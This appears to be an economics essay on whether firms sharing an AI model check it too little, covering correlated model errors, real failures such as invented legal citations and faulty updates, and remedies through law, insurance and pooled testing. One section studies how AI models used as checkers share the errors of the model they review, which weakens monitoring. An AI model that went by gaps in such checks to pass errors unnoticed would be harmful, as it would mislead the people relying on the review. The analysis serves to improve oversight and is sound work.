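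A researcher could tell whether firms imitate each other if the ruling affected only half of the firms in a trade. Without imitation, the affected firms would add two hours and the rest would add nothing. With imitation, the affected firms would add an hour and a half and the rest would add half an hour, because the trade's average would have gone up by an hour. The average increase is the same in both cases, so the researcher would have to look at the firms the ruling did not affect. A rule that applies only to firms above a certain size, or starts earlier in one country than in another, could provide such a comparison, but an update to the shared model could not, because it reaches all its users at once.

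A firm's competitors also overlap only partly with the other users of its AI model. Alder competes with Birch, but it might share its model with a hospital. If Alder changes its checks after the hospital reports a fault, the hospital probably influenced it through the model's provider. If Alder reacts to Birch's tests but never to the hospital's, the influence more likely comes through customers or courts.

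An experiment could be more direct. Researchers could ask firms how many of their rivals they think run tests, then tell a randomly chosen half of them the true number. Firms that had guessed too low should then test more if their choices are complements, less if they are free-riding, and the same amount if neither applies. The researchers would have to track what the firms did afterwards, because firms might not carry out the testing they say they plan.

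It would also help to know what a check costs a firm and what it saves when no rival checks. If the check saves more than it costs even then, no low-checking equilibrium exists for that firm, and it must have another reason for skipping the check. Some deployers could work this out from their own logs and claims records. None of the survey results above includes that comparison, or what respondents believe about their competitors' checks. A supervisor such as EIOPA, which already surveys hundreds of insurers, could ask each one which model it uses, when it last tested the model, what the test cost and found, and how many rivals it thinks do the same. The answers would be most useful if the supervisor asked the same insurers again a year later.

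## Shared errors and failures on record

Surveys don't settle whether firms' checks affect one another. Other evidence on this comes from measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes and from records of past failures.

### When both firms adopt the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. Under fairly mild conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

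Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 40.6% | 37.5% |
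| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Using the algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms use it and each ends up at 40.0% instead of 40.6%. The firm that hires second loses the benefit of an independent ranking, so if the algorithm ranks the good candidate last, neither firm hires that person.

This is a prisoner's dilemma over adoption, with a single equilibrium. It shows why an independent second opinion can be worth more than a more accurate one that repeats the first. It doesn't show that firms check too little, because neither firm can check a ranking before relying on it.

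### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that switching to another company's model gives limited protection against shared errors.

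The models are now old, and part of their agreement may come from the questions themselves. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters each tossed a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts were unrelated.

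Even a high correlation need not be harmful. Raghavan later reconsidered the harms of a shared algorithm with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They address the common worry that if all employers use one algorithm, the same people will be rejected everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They think a stronger objection is that several different algorithms draw on more information than one, although a single algorithm that combined them all could do as well.

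Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs doesn't apply to insurance claims, because the number of claims insurers refuse isn't fixed. The worry about being shut out everywhere doesn't apply either, since a customer whose claim Alder refuses can't take it to Birch. But Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other problems easier to detect, and this does apply to insurers that share a model.

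Suppose Alder thinks there is a 20% chance that its model confuses dates, and that finding the fault would save €30,000. A test is worth €6,000 to Alder, less than the €10,000 it costs. If Birch tests the same model and publishes the result, Alder no longer needs its own test. It can tell its handlers to look up the dates if Birch found the fault, and carry on as before if Birch didn't. If the two insurers used unrelated models, Alder would learn little from Birch's result. Correlated errors therefore make free-riding more likely, provided firms hear about one another's findings.

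### A second copy as a checker

Correlation has the opposite effect when the checker is itself an AI model, because a check is useful only if the checker notices what the first model got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept one is

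p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' verdicts from the models' internal activity. The two middle correlations in the table are their averages, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the verdicts, the share rose slightly. The last row of the table suggests that a more accurate checker can help more than one from a different family.

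Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the 51 items may have been open to more than one reading.

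A second copy of the same model still catches some errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7% of them, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that had written insecure programs correctly identified 70 of 89 as insecure when asked to review them. (A reviewer that called every program insecure would have scored 89.)

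*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites companion research in which one copy of a model handed its work to another. Both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but changing only the vendor did not.

The type of error probably explains some of the difference. A model can write careless code and then find the flaw when reviewing it, because writing and reviewing are different tasks. Alder's model gets dates wrong because it misreads long files, and a second copy would probably misread the same files too.

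*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure Alder could use, which compares how often a checker misses a model's own errors with how often it misses errors from another source. Suppose Alder's staff insert 100 wrong dates into summaries and the second copy misses 20. If it misses 90 of 100 wrong dates that the model produced itself, the ratio is 4.5. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1. An auditor who didn't know the ratio might expect the second copy to let through 20 in 100 of the model's errors instead of 90. Hiring an outside firm wouldn't help if that firm used the same model. A simple program that compared the date in the summary with the date on the claim form would not share the model's misreading.

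### Heartbleed

A well-documented failure can show that a mechanism operates, but not how often it does. The cases below differ in what a check would have cost, who bore the loss, and whether a firm's gain from checking depended on other firms.

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A feature released in 2012 let a visitor ask a server to send back a short message. The server never checked that the message was as long as the visitor claimed. A visitor could therefore send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was nearby in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. When the fault became public in April 2014, the internet company Netcraft estimated that it affected about 17% of encrypted websites.

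Few people read the code, though anyone could. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work. One colleague reviewed the new feature before its release and missed the mistake. A specialist review of the whole program would have been expensive for a small shop but cheap for a bank or a search company. The losses fell on the firms that ran the servers and on their customers. For example, Canada's tax agency reported that someone had used the fault to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

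A large firm would probably have gained from reviewing the code even if no other firm did, but it could also rely on another firm's review. After two years, an engineer at Google and a team at the security company Codenomicon found the fault independently at about the same time. Most other firms learned of it from the public announcement, although a few large ones had heard earlier and already repaired their servers.

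Within weeks of Heartbleed, a dozen or so technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had promised money for OpenSSL and similar projects. Firms that had relied on others to check the code would likely react this way on learning that nobody else was checking it. But the companies also learned how much damage such a fault could do, which may also explain the pledges.

### An update that customers could not test

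On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that detects attacks on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and many needed repair by hand.

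CrowdStrike could easily have caught the fault by installing the update on a few ordinary computers first. Its customers could not do the same, because the setting that let them stay on an older version of the program did not cover this kind of update. Yet they bore most of the loss, which the insurance firm Parametrix estimated at $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone, excluding Microsoft. The case is therefore about a provider's testing and what its contracts made it pay for, not about a low-checking equilibrium among customers, who had no means of checking.

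CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and to let customers decide when to receive them. The benefit of waiting depends on what other customers do. A firm that waits a day learns from the firms that didn't, but goes that day without protection against new attacks. If every firm waited, none would learn anything from the delay. A deployer faces a similar choice when its provider offers both a fixed version of a model and one that changes.

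### A fault that reached several AI deployers

In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse, as Anthropic reported publicly the following month. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. It also affected firms that used the model through Amazon's cloud service, though far less often. The model itself had not changed, so the fault was in a shared service rather than in what the model had learned.

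Users began to complain about the problem in early August. Anthropic's own tests had missed it, and the company could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback until they became more frequent late in the month. A deployer that had noticed nothing could get a full explanation only from the account in September.

A single deployer would have struggled to detect the fault in its early weeks. Suppose a deployer checks 1,000 answers a day and normally finds 20 bad ones. If half of the misdirected requests produced a bad answer, it would find about 24, a difference that could easily be chance. If fifty such deployers combined their results for a day, they would find 1,200 bad answers instead of the expected 1,000, which is very unlikely to be chance. For rare faults like this one, firms' checks can therefore be complements, with each firm's monitoring worth little alone and more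 when others monitor too, at least until enough of them take part. But Anthropic's account contains no evidence that deployers checked less because they expected others to check less.

### Invented citations in court

Since 2023, courts have dealt with a growing number of filings that cite decisions an AI model made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of them, which had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) described it on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), also includes suspected cases.

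Checking whether a cited decision exists is simple, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for doing it. Hicks also notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, so the total is weaker evidence about firms than it seems. When a lawyer is responsible, courts usually penalize that lawyer or the lawyer's firm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. The lawyers had earlier responded to doubts about the decisions they cited by submitting copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

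Lawyers who check their own citations protect themselves even if lawyers at other firms don't check theirs. This is evidence against a coordination failure as the cause of unchecked citations. It suggests inattention or staff with too little time, though there are other explanations.

A lawyer may skip checking citations as a calculated gamble. Suppose looking up a brief's citations costs $100 of the lawyer's time, an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake, and the court notices half of the fakes. The check is then worth doing only if getting caught costs more than $4,000. A lawyer who thought the chance of a fake was 1% would skip the check unless getting caught cost more than $20,000. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, so lawyers who expect few errors from a product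 because it is made for them may be too optimistic.

Some lawyers submitted faulty corrections after they were caught. A gamble can't easily explain this, because by then both the risk and the penalty were obvious. Masnick, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, described lawyers who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, removed the quotation marks, and left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's committee on AI, and the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court spared the firm and fined him $2,500.

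Lawyers might also skip the check because they expect a colleague who signs the same brief to do it. This would be free-riding within one firm rather than between firms, and a partner can end it by assigning the check to a specific person. It is less plausible that lawyers skip the check because doing so is customary, since courts have kept imposing penalties as cases have become common.

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If so, it doesn't show whether lawyers are checking more. The latest figures may also rise, because some decisions take time to come to light.

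A count of cases can't show how common the problem is without the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, and it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. An audit of scientific papers can find those unnoticed fakes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. That is about one in 760 of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 alone is higher because the audit also covered other years. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the invented references. These were especially common in papers by small teams. We would expect the opposite if co-authors were leaving the check to one another, although small teams may also rely more on AI.

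### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system that Deloitte, a consulting firm, had written for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

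The original report listed 141 references. At five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in about twelve hours. If staff time cost A$150 an hour, the check would have cost roughly A$1,800, or 0.4% of the fee. Deloitte lost far more than that through the refund alone, and its reputation also suffered. Whether a rival checked its own references would hardly have changed this comparison, so the case again looks more like a failure inside one firm than one between firms.

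Similar reports have since come to light. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. Deloitte had delivered it before the Australian errors became known, so it doesn't show that the firm failed to learn from them. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Western Australia's request in October 2026 for money back over a report on universities, which contained fake references and wrong sums. Sherman (2026) reports in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* that Deloitte's rival KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found invented citations in it.

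Consultants seem to face weaker penalties than lawyers. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, reports that the Canadian province's watchdog said it could not investigate the firm. In New Zealand, the mayor of Wellington said AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The report counted some staff twice. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that Deloitte had offered no refund and that the report's fine print warned readers not to base decisions on it. When a client can't easily spot errors and gets little back when it does, a consultant may check too little simply because the client bears most of the loss.

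Competition might also play a part. It is unlikely to explain why a firm skips a check that costs 0.4% of its fee, but finding staff counted twice in a set of figures takes much longer than looking up a reference. If a full review raised a consultant's price by 10% and clients couldn't see the difference, consultants would face much the same choice as the insurers that lose sales by reviewing their quotes.

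## Rules, insurance and shared testing

A regulator that wants the three insurers to test more could pay them, fine them, publish what they do or arrange a test for all of them. The insurers' reason for skipping the test determines which of these works and how long it must continue. The table shows four earlier versions of their problem, in which a test costs €10,000.

| Why the insurers skip the test | Remedy | Cost of the remedy | If the remedy ends |
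|---|---|---|---|
| A correct file needs a correct counterpart | Pay one insurer to test | Just over €4,000, once | All three keep testing |
| Each firm's fault reports help the rest | Pay every insurer to test | Just over €12,000, every time | All three stop |
| One report is enough, and each waits for another | Split the cost of one test | €3,333 per insurer, every time | Each waits for another again |
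| Customers bear most of the harm | Make insurers compensate customers | No subsidy | All three stop |

Only the first row is a coordination failure. The payment covers what a lone tester would lose. Once one insurer tests, the other two gain by following, and the first then has reason to continue without the payment. A believable announcement could replace the payment. The insurers could also sign a pledge that takes effect only if all three sign, so that none risks testing alone. Nobody would have to enforce this pledge afterwards. In the second row, the same pledge would fail without enforcement, because each insurer gains €4,000 by stopping while the others continue.

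In practice, a push may need to last longer than this calculation suggests. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, only half of the groups that had risen above zero effort stayed at their new level after the higher bonus ended. Firms also usually can't see each other's tests, so a regulator would do well to continue the push until it can show each firm that the others are testing.

None of these remedies helps much if Alder already requires checks but its handlers skip them because their bonus rewards speed. A fine might push Alder to change the bonus, but an agreement with Birch and Cedar would not.

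A legal duty to test appeals to a regulator that doesn't know why insurers test too little. In most of these situations, an expected penalty of just over €4,000 for skipping the test is enough to make each insurer test, regardless of what its rivals do. But where one report is enough, an insurer gains nothing from testing once a rival has tested. The penalty would then have to exceed the full €10,000 cost of a test, and the three insurers would spend €30,000 in total when a single €10,000 test would be enough.

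### Duties in European law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act covers firms that use high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these firms must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A firm that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't require firms to test a system before they use it.

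These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there can be no evidence of their effect until they apply.

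Alder's claim summaries would probably fall outside the rules even in 2028, because the insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, not motor or home claims. Financial firms can also meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules.

Where Article 26 does apply, it raises the solo benefit of monitoring. Standard Intelligence's handbook for deployers puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If monitoring removed even a 1% chance of a €500,000 fine, it would be worth €5,000 more to a firm, however many of its rivals neglected it. But the duty to report faults begins only when a firm has reason to suspect a problem, so a firm that monitors badly has less to report and is less likely to have to switch its tool off.

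Inspectors also mostly see documents. Suppose Alder can satisfy an inspector with either a real test that costs €10,000 and saves it €6,000, or a superficial one that costs €1,000 and finds nothing. It would choose the superficial test, because it would lose €1,000 instead of €4,000. In the collision story, a testing requirement that superficial tests can satisfy could even hide a low-checking equilibrium, because every insurer would have a test on file and none would have a reason to run a real one.

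Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real. The fixed cost of a test does fall most heavily on small firms. Alder's test costs it 20 cents a claim, but the same test would cost an insurer with 1,000 claims a year €10 a claim. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the amendment also simplifies smaller organisations' obligations. Exempting small firms does little harm where the largest firms pass on most of the risk, as in Heal and Kunreuther's work on tipping, but it leaves the small firms' own customers with less protection.

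The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must compensate people for death, injury and damage to their property even if it took reasonable care. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose claim Alder wrongly refuses can't use it. But suppose Alder gave customers an app, and one of them was injured because its AI output wrongly described a flooded boiler as safe to switch on. Alder could be liable as the maker of the app, and the model's provider as the maker of a defective component.

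Such a rule weakens the link that custom creates between firms, because courts applying the directive judge a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, not by what is usual in the trade. If Alder had to pay for every such injury, the test in the earlier boiler example would be worth €26,000 even if no other insurer ran one. In practice it would be worth less, because an injured customer still has to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect in technically complex cases.

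### What bank supervisors ask

US guidance from 2011 told banks how to choose, validate and monitor models that they buy. According to IBM, regulators expected each bank to test a model's results on its own business.

In April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still says it is important to validate vendors' products, but a footnote excludes generative AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) says the old guidance implicitly covered generative AI. On that reading, banks have a weaker formal reason to validate a foundation model than they had a year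 earlier.

According to the Federal Reserve's text, a similar model can pose different risks at two banks, so one bank's validation can't fully replace another's. The text also lets outside parties carry out the validation, so nothing in it stops several banks from hiring the same tester for the part of the model they share.

Supervisors have since returned to the subject with softer measures. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents. (It calls AI "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for it.) OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, and that how the bank uses a system matters more than how sophisticated the system is. The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework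 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own list of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

An examiner's question can give a bank a reason to test even when no rule requires it, because a bank that can't answer may expect more questions. That reason doesn't depend on what other banks do. If examiners instead judged each bank by what its peers did, they would create the same dependence as legal custom, and a bank that didn't test would look acceptable as long as no other bank tested.

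Examiners can also see how much testing goes on across firms, which most firms can't. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three US regulators are asking banks how they use advanced AI models. If the problem is a coordination failure, the regulators could make the announcement needed to address it by publishing the share of banks that test a widely used model, without naming any. The same figure could reduce testing if banks are free-riding, because a bank that learned many others were testing might stop.

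### Insurers' exclusions

Many firms carry liability insurance that would pay for some of the harm their AI tools cause, which weakens their incentive to check those tools. Suppose an engineering firm's AI tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a €500,000 loss, and a €3,000 test would halve that chance. The test saves €5,000 on average, more than it costs. But if the firm's insurer pays 80% of any loss, the test saves the firm itself only €1,000, so the firm skips it.

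Insurers have begun preparing to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy forms for US insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Most policies still don't mention AI, however, Rosanes (2026) reported in September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. AIG, a large insurer, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to Tom's Hardware.

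Insurers say they worry about many firms sharing one model. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could bear a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once from one AI provider's mistake. If an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim each year, it expects to pay €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than about €13 million. If a common error makes all the firms fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

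An exclusion raises the solo benefit of checking. The engineering firm would save the full €5,000 by testing, whether or not any other firm did, so it would test. But an exclusion encourages testing only for losses that the firm could pay. If a loss of €200,000 would bankrupt the firm, testing would save it only €2,000, so it would skip the test again. Its victims would also have no insurer to claim from.

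Insurers could create the same incentive without removing the cover by offering better terms to firms that test. The test would save the insurer €4,000, so the insurer could cut a testing firm's premium by up to that amount. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for this kind of approach. A few insurers have started to do this. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about a customer's AI governance before they offer cover, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool. However, these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

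To offer a discount for testing, an insurer has to know that the test took place. CSIS names verification as the main obstacle, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. A questionnaire, like a legal duty, encourages firms to do only enough to meet the requirement on paper.

An insurer that covers forty of the fifty firms using a model gets much of the benefit when the provider fixes a fault, so it may find it worthwhile to pay for a test that none of the forty would buy. Car insurers do something similar by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. No study yet shows whether AI exclusions or conditions in insurance policies have changed how much firms check. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler,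 2026) quotes a lawyer who doesn't yet know how broad the exclusions will be.

### One test or fifty

The provider is the natural party to run a test that serves every deployer. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary and includes no commitments from deployers. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January 2027. An auditor of those controls might ask whether a provider tests its model on long documents, but would be unlikely to test the model on Alder's claim files.

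A central test misses faults that come from how each firm uses the model. Suppose fifty firms share a model with ten faults that affect all of them. Each firm also has eight faults of its own, which come from its forms, its instructions to the model or the way its staff use the answers. Each fault that remains after testing costs a firm €2,000. A firm's own test costs €12,000 and finds half of the shared faults and half of its own. The provider can find eight of the ten shared faults for €100,000, or €2,000 per firm if it passes on the cost.

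| Arrangement | Faults left at each firm | Cost of faults and testing to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm runs its own full test | 9 | €30,000 |
| The provider tests and the firms stop | 10 | €22,000 |
| The provider tests and each firm tests only its own use | 6 | €20,000 |

Once the provider has tested, a firm's full test would find only five more faults, worth €10,000, so the firm stops testing, much as firms do in Tsoy's model. The firms save money, but each is left with ten faults instead of nine, and customers who suffer from those faults are worse off. The last row assumes that a narrower test for €6,000 finds four of a firm's own faults. Firms would choose this test voluntarily if they knew what the provider's test had covered, but they can't learn that from a certificate stating only that the model passed an audit.

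If firms all rely on one test, its mistakes also affect all of them. Anthropic's tests missed the fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Fifty separate tests are wasteful when they look for the same thing, but they are less likely to miss the same faults if different people design them.

Firms can also pool tests without the provider. In 2017 several large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, set up a company called TruSight to assess their shared suppliers once and share the results with all the banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and insurers, in some cases allows several firms to take part in a single security test of a technology supplier. Both arrangements mainly concern security and reliability rather than output errors such as wrong dates in a summary, but the same method would suit a fault in a model that affects every firm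 using it.

If every firm can see shared test results, each has a reason to wait for others to test. Suppose instead that the three insurers share their results through a club that only insurers that test may join. Each reports different faults, and members can work around them without the provider's help. As before, a test saves its owner €6,000 and each other member €3,000. If all three test, each gains €2,000. One that stopped would gain nothing, because it would lose access to the others' findings. A lone tester still loses €4,000. The club therefore turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, which a one-time intervention could solve. The drawback is that an insurer outside the club and its customers remain exposed to faults that members already know how to avoid.

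A channel for reporting flaws can be open to all if it makes reports easy and safe to send. CSIS proposes a US database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, which offers pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. That protection would remove a deployer's fear that a written report could count against it, which is one reason to stay silent. Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standard flaw reports and legal protection for outside researchers, along with a system to send each report to every company it might affect. Such channels make it easier to report a known fault, but they help less with finding one, which usually takes more work.

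CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify firms' AI controls. Insurers could then rely on a verifier's report instead of a questionnaire. But if firms chose and paid their own verifiers, the verifiers might compete by being lenient.

### When rivals agree to check

Competitors that agree on how much to check may break competition law, which restricts agreements on quality and service as well as on price. The risk is greatest where checking slows the firms down. In the broker example, each insurer gains €16,000 if they all review their quotes by hand, but the broker waits longer for every quote. An agreement to review quotes by hand would therefore look much like an agreement to offer worse service.

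The insurers might reply that their rivalry made the quotes unreliable. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price before a client chose an engineer, because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

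A safety agreement between firms can also limit how safe they make their products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI deployers could be tempted to do the same as the carmakers, since the competing firms in Tsoy's model would all gain from agreeing to do less safety training.

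Defenders of joint testing answer that it needs no agreement on prices, launch dates or the speed of service. An outside tester can collect the results and release only what concerns the model, and each firm can still do more testing of its own. EU guidelines treat joint standards more favourably if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent and nobody is obliged to comply. In 2014 the US competition authorities considered properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of known faults in a shared AI model is more like that technical information than like a price list.

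The cause of the skipped checks matters here too. In a coordination failure, each insurer could truthfully state that it tests, and none would need to punish another for stopping. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firms need penalties, and a group of rivals that monitors its members and punishes those that break the agreement looks a lot like a cartel. In that case, a supervisor can require the testing, so that the insurers don't have to agree on anything.
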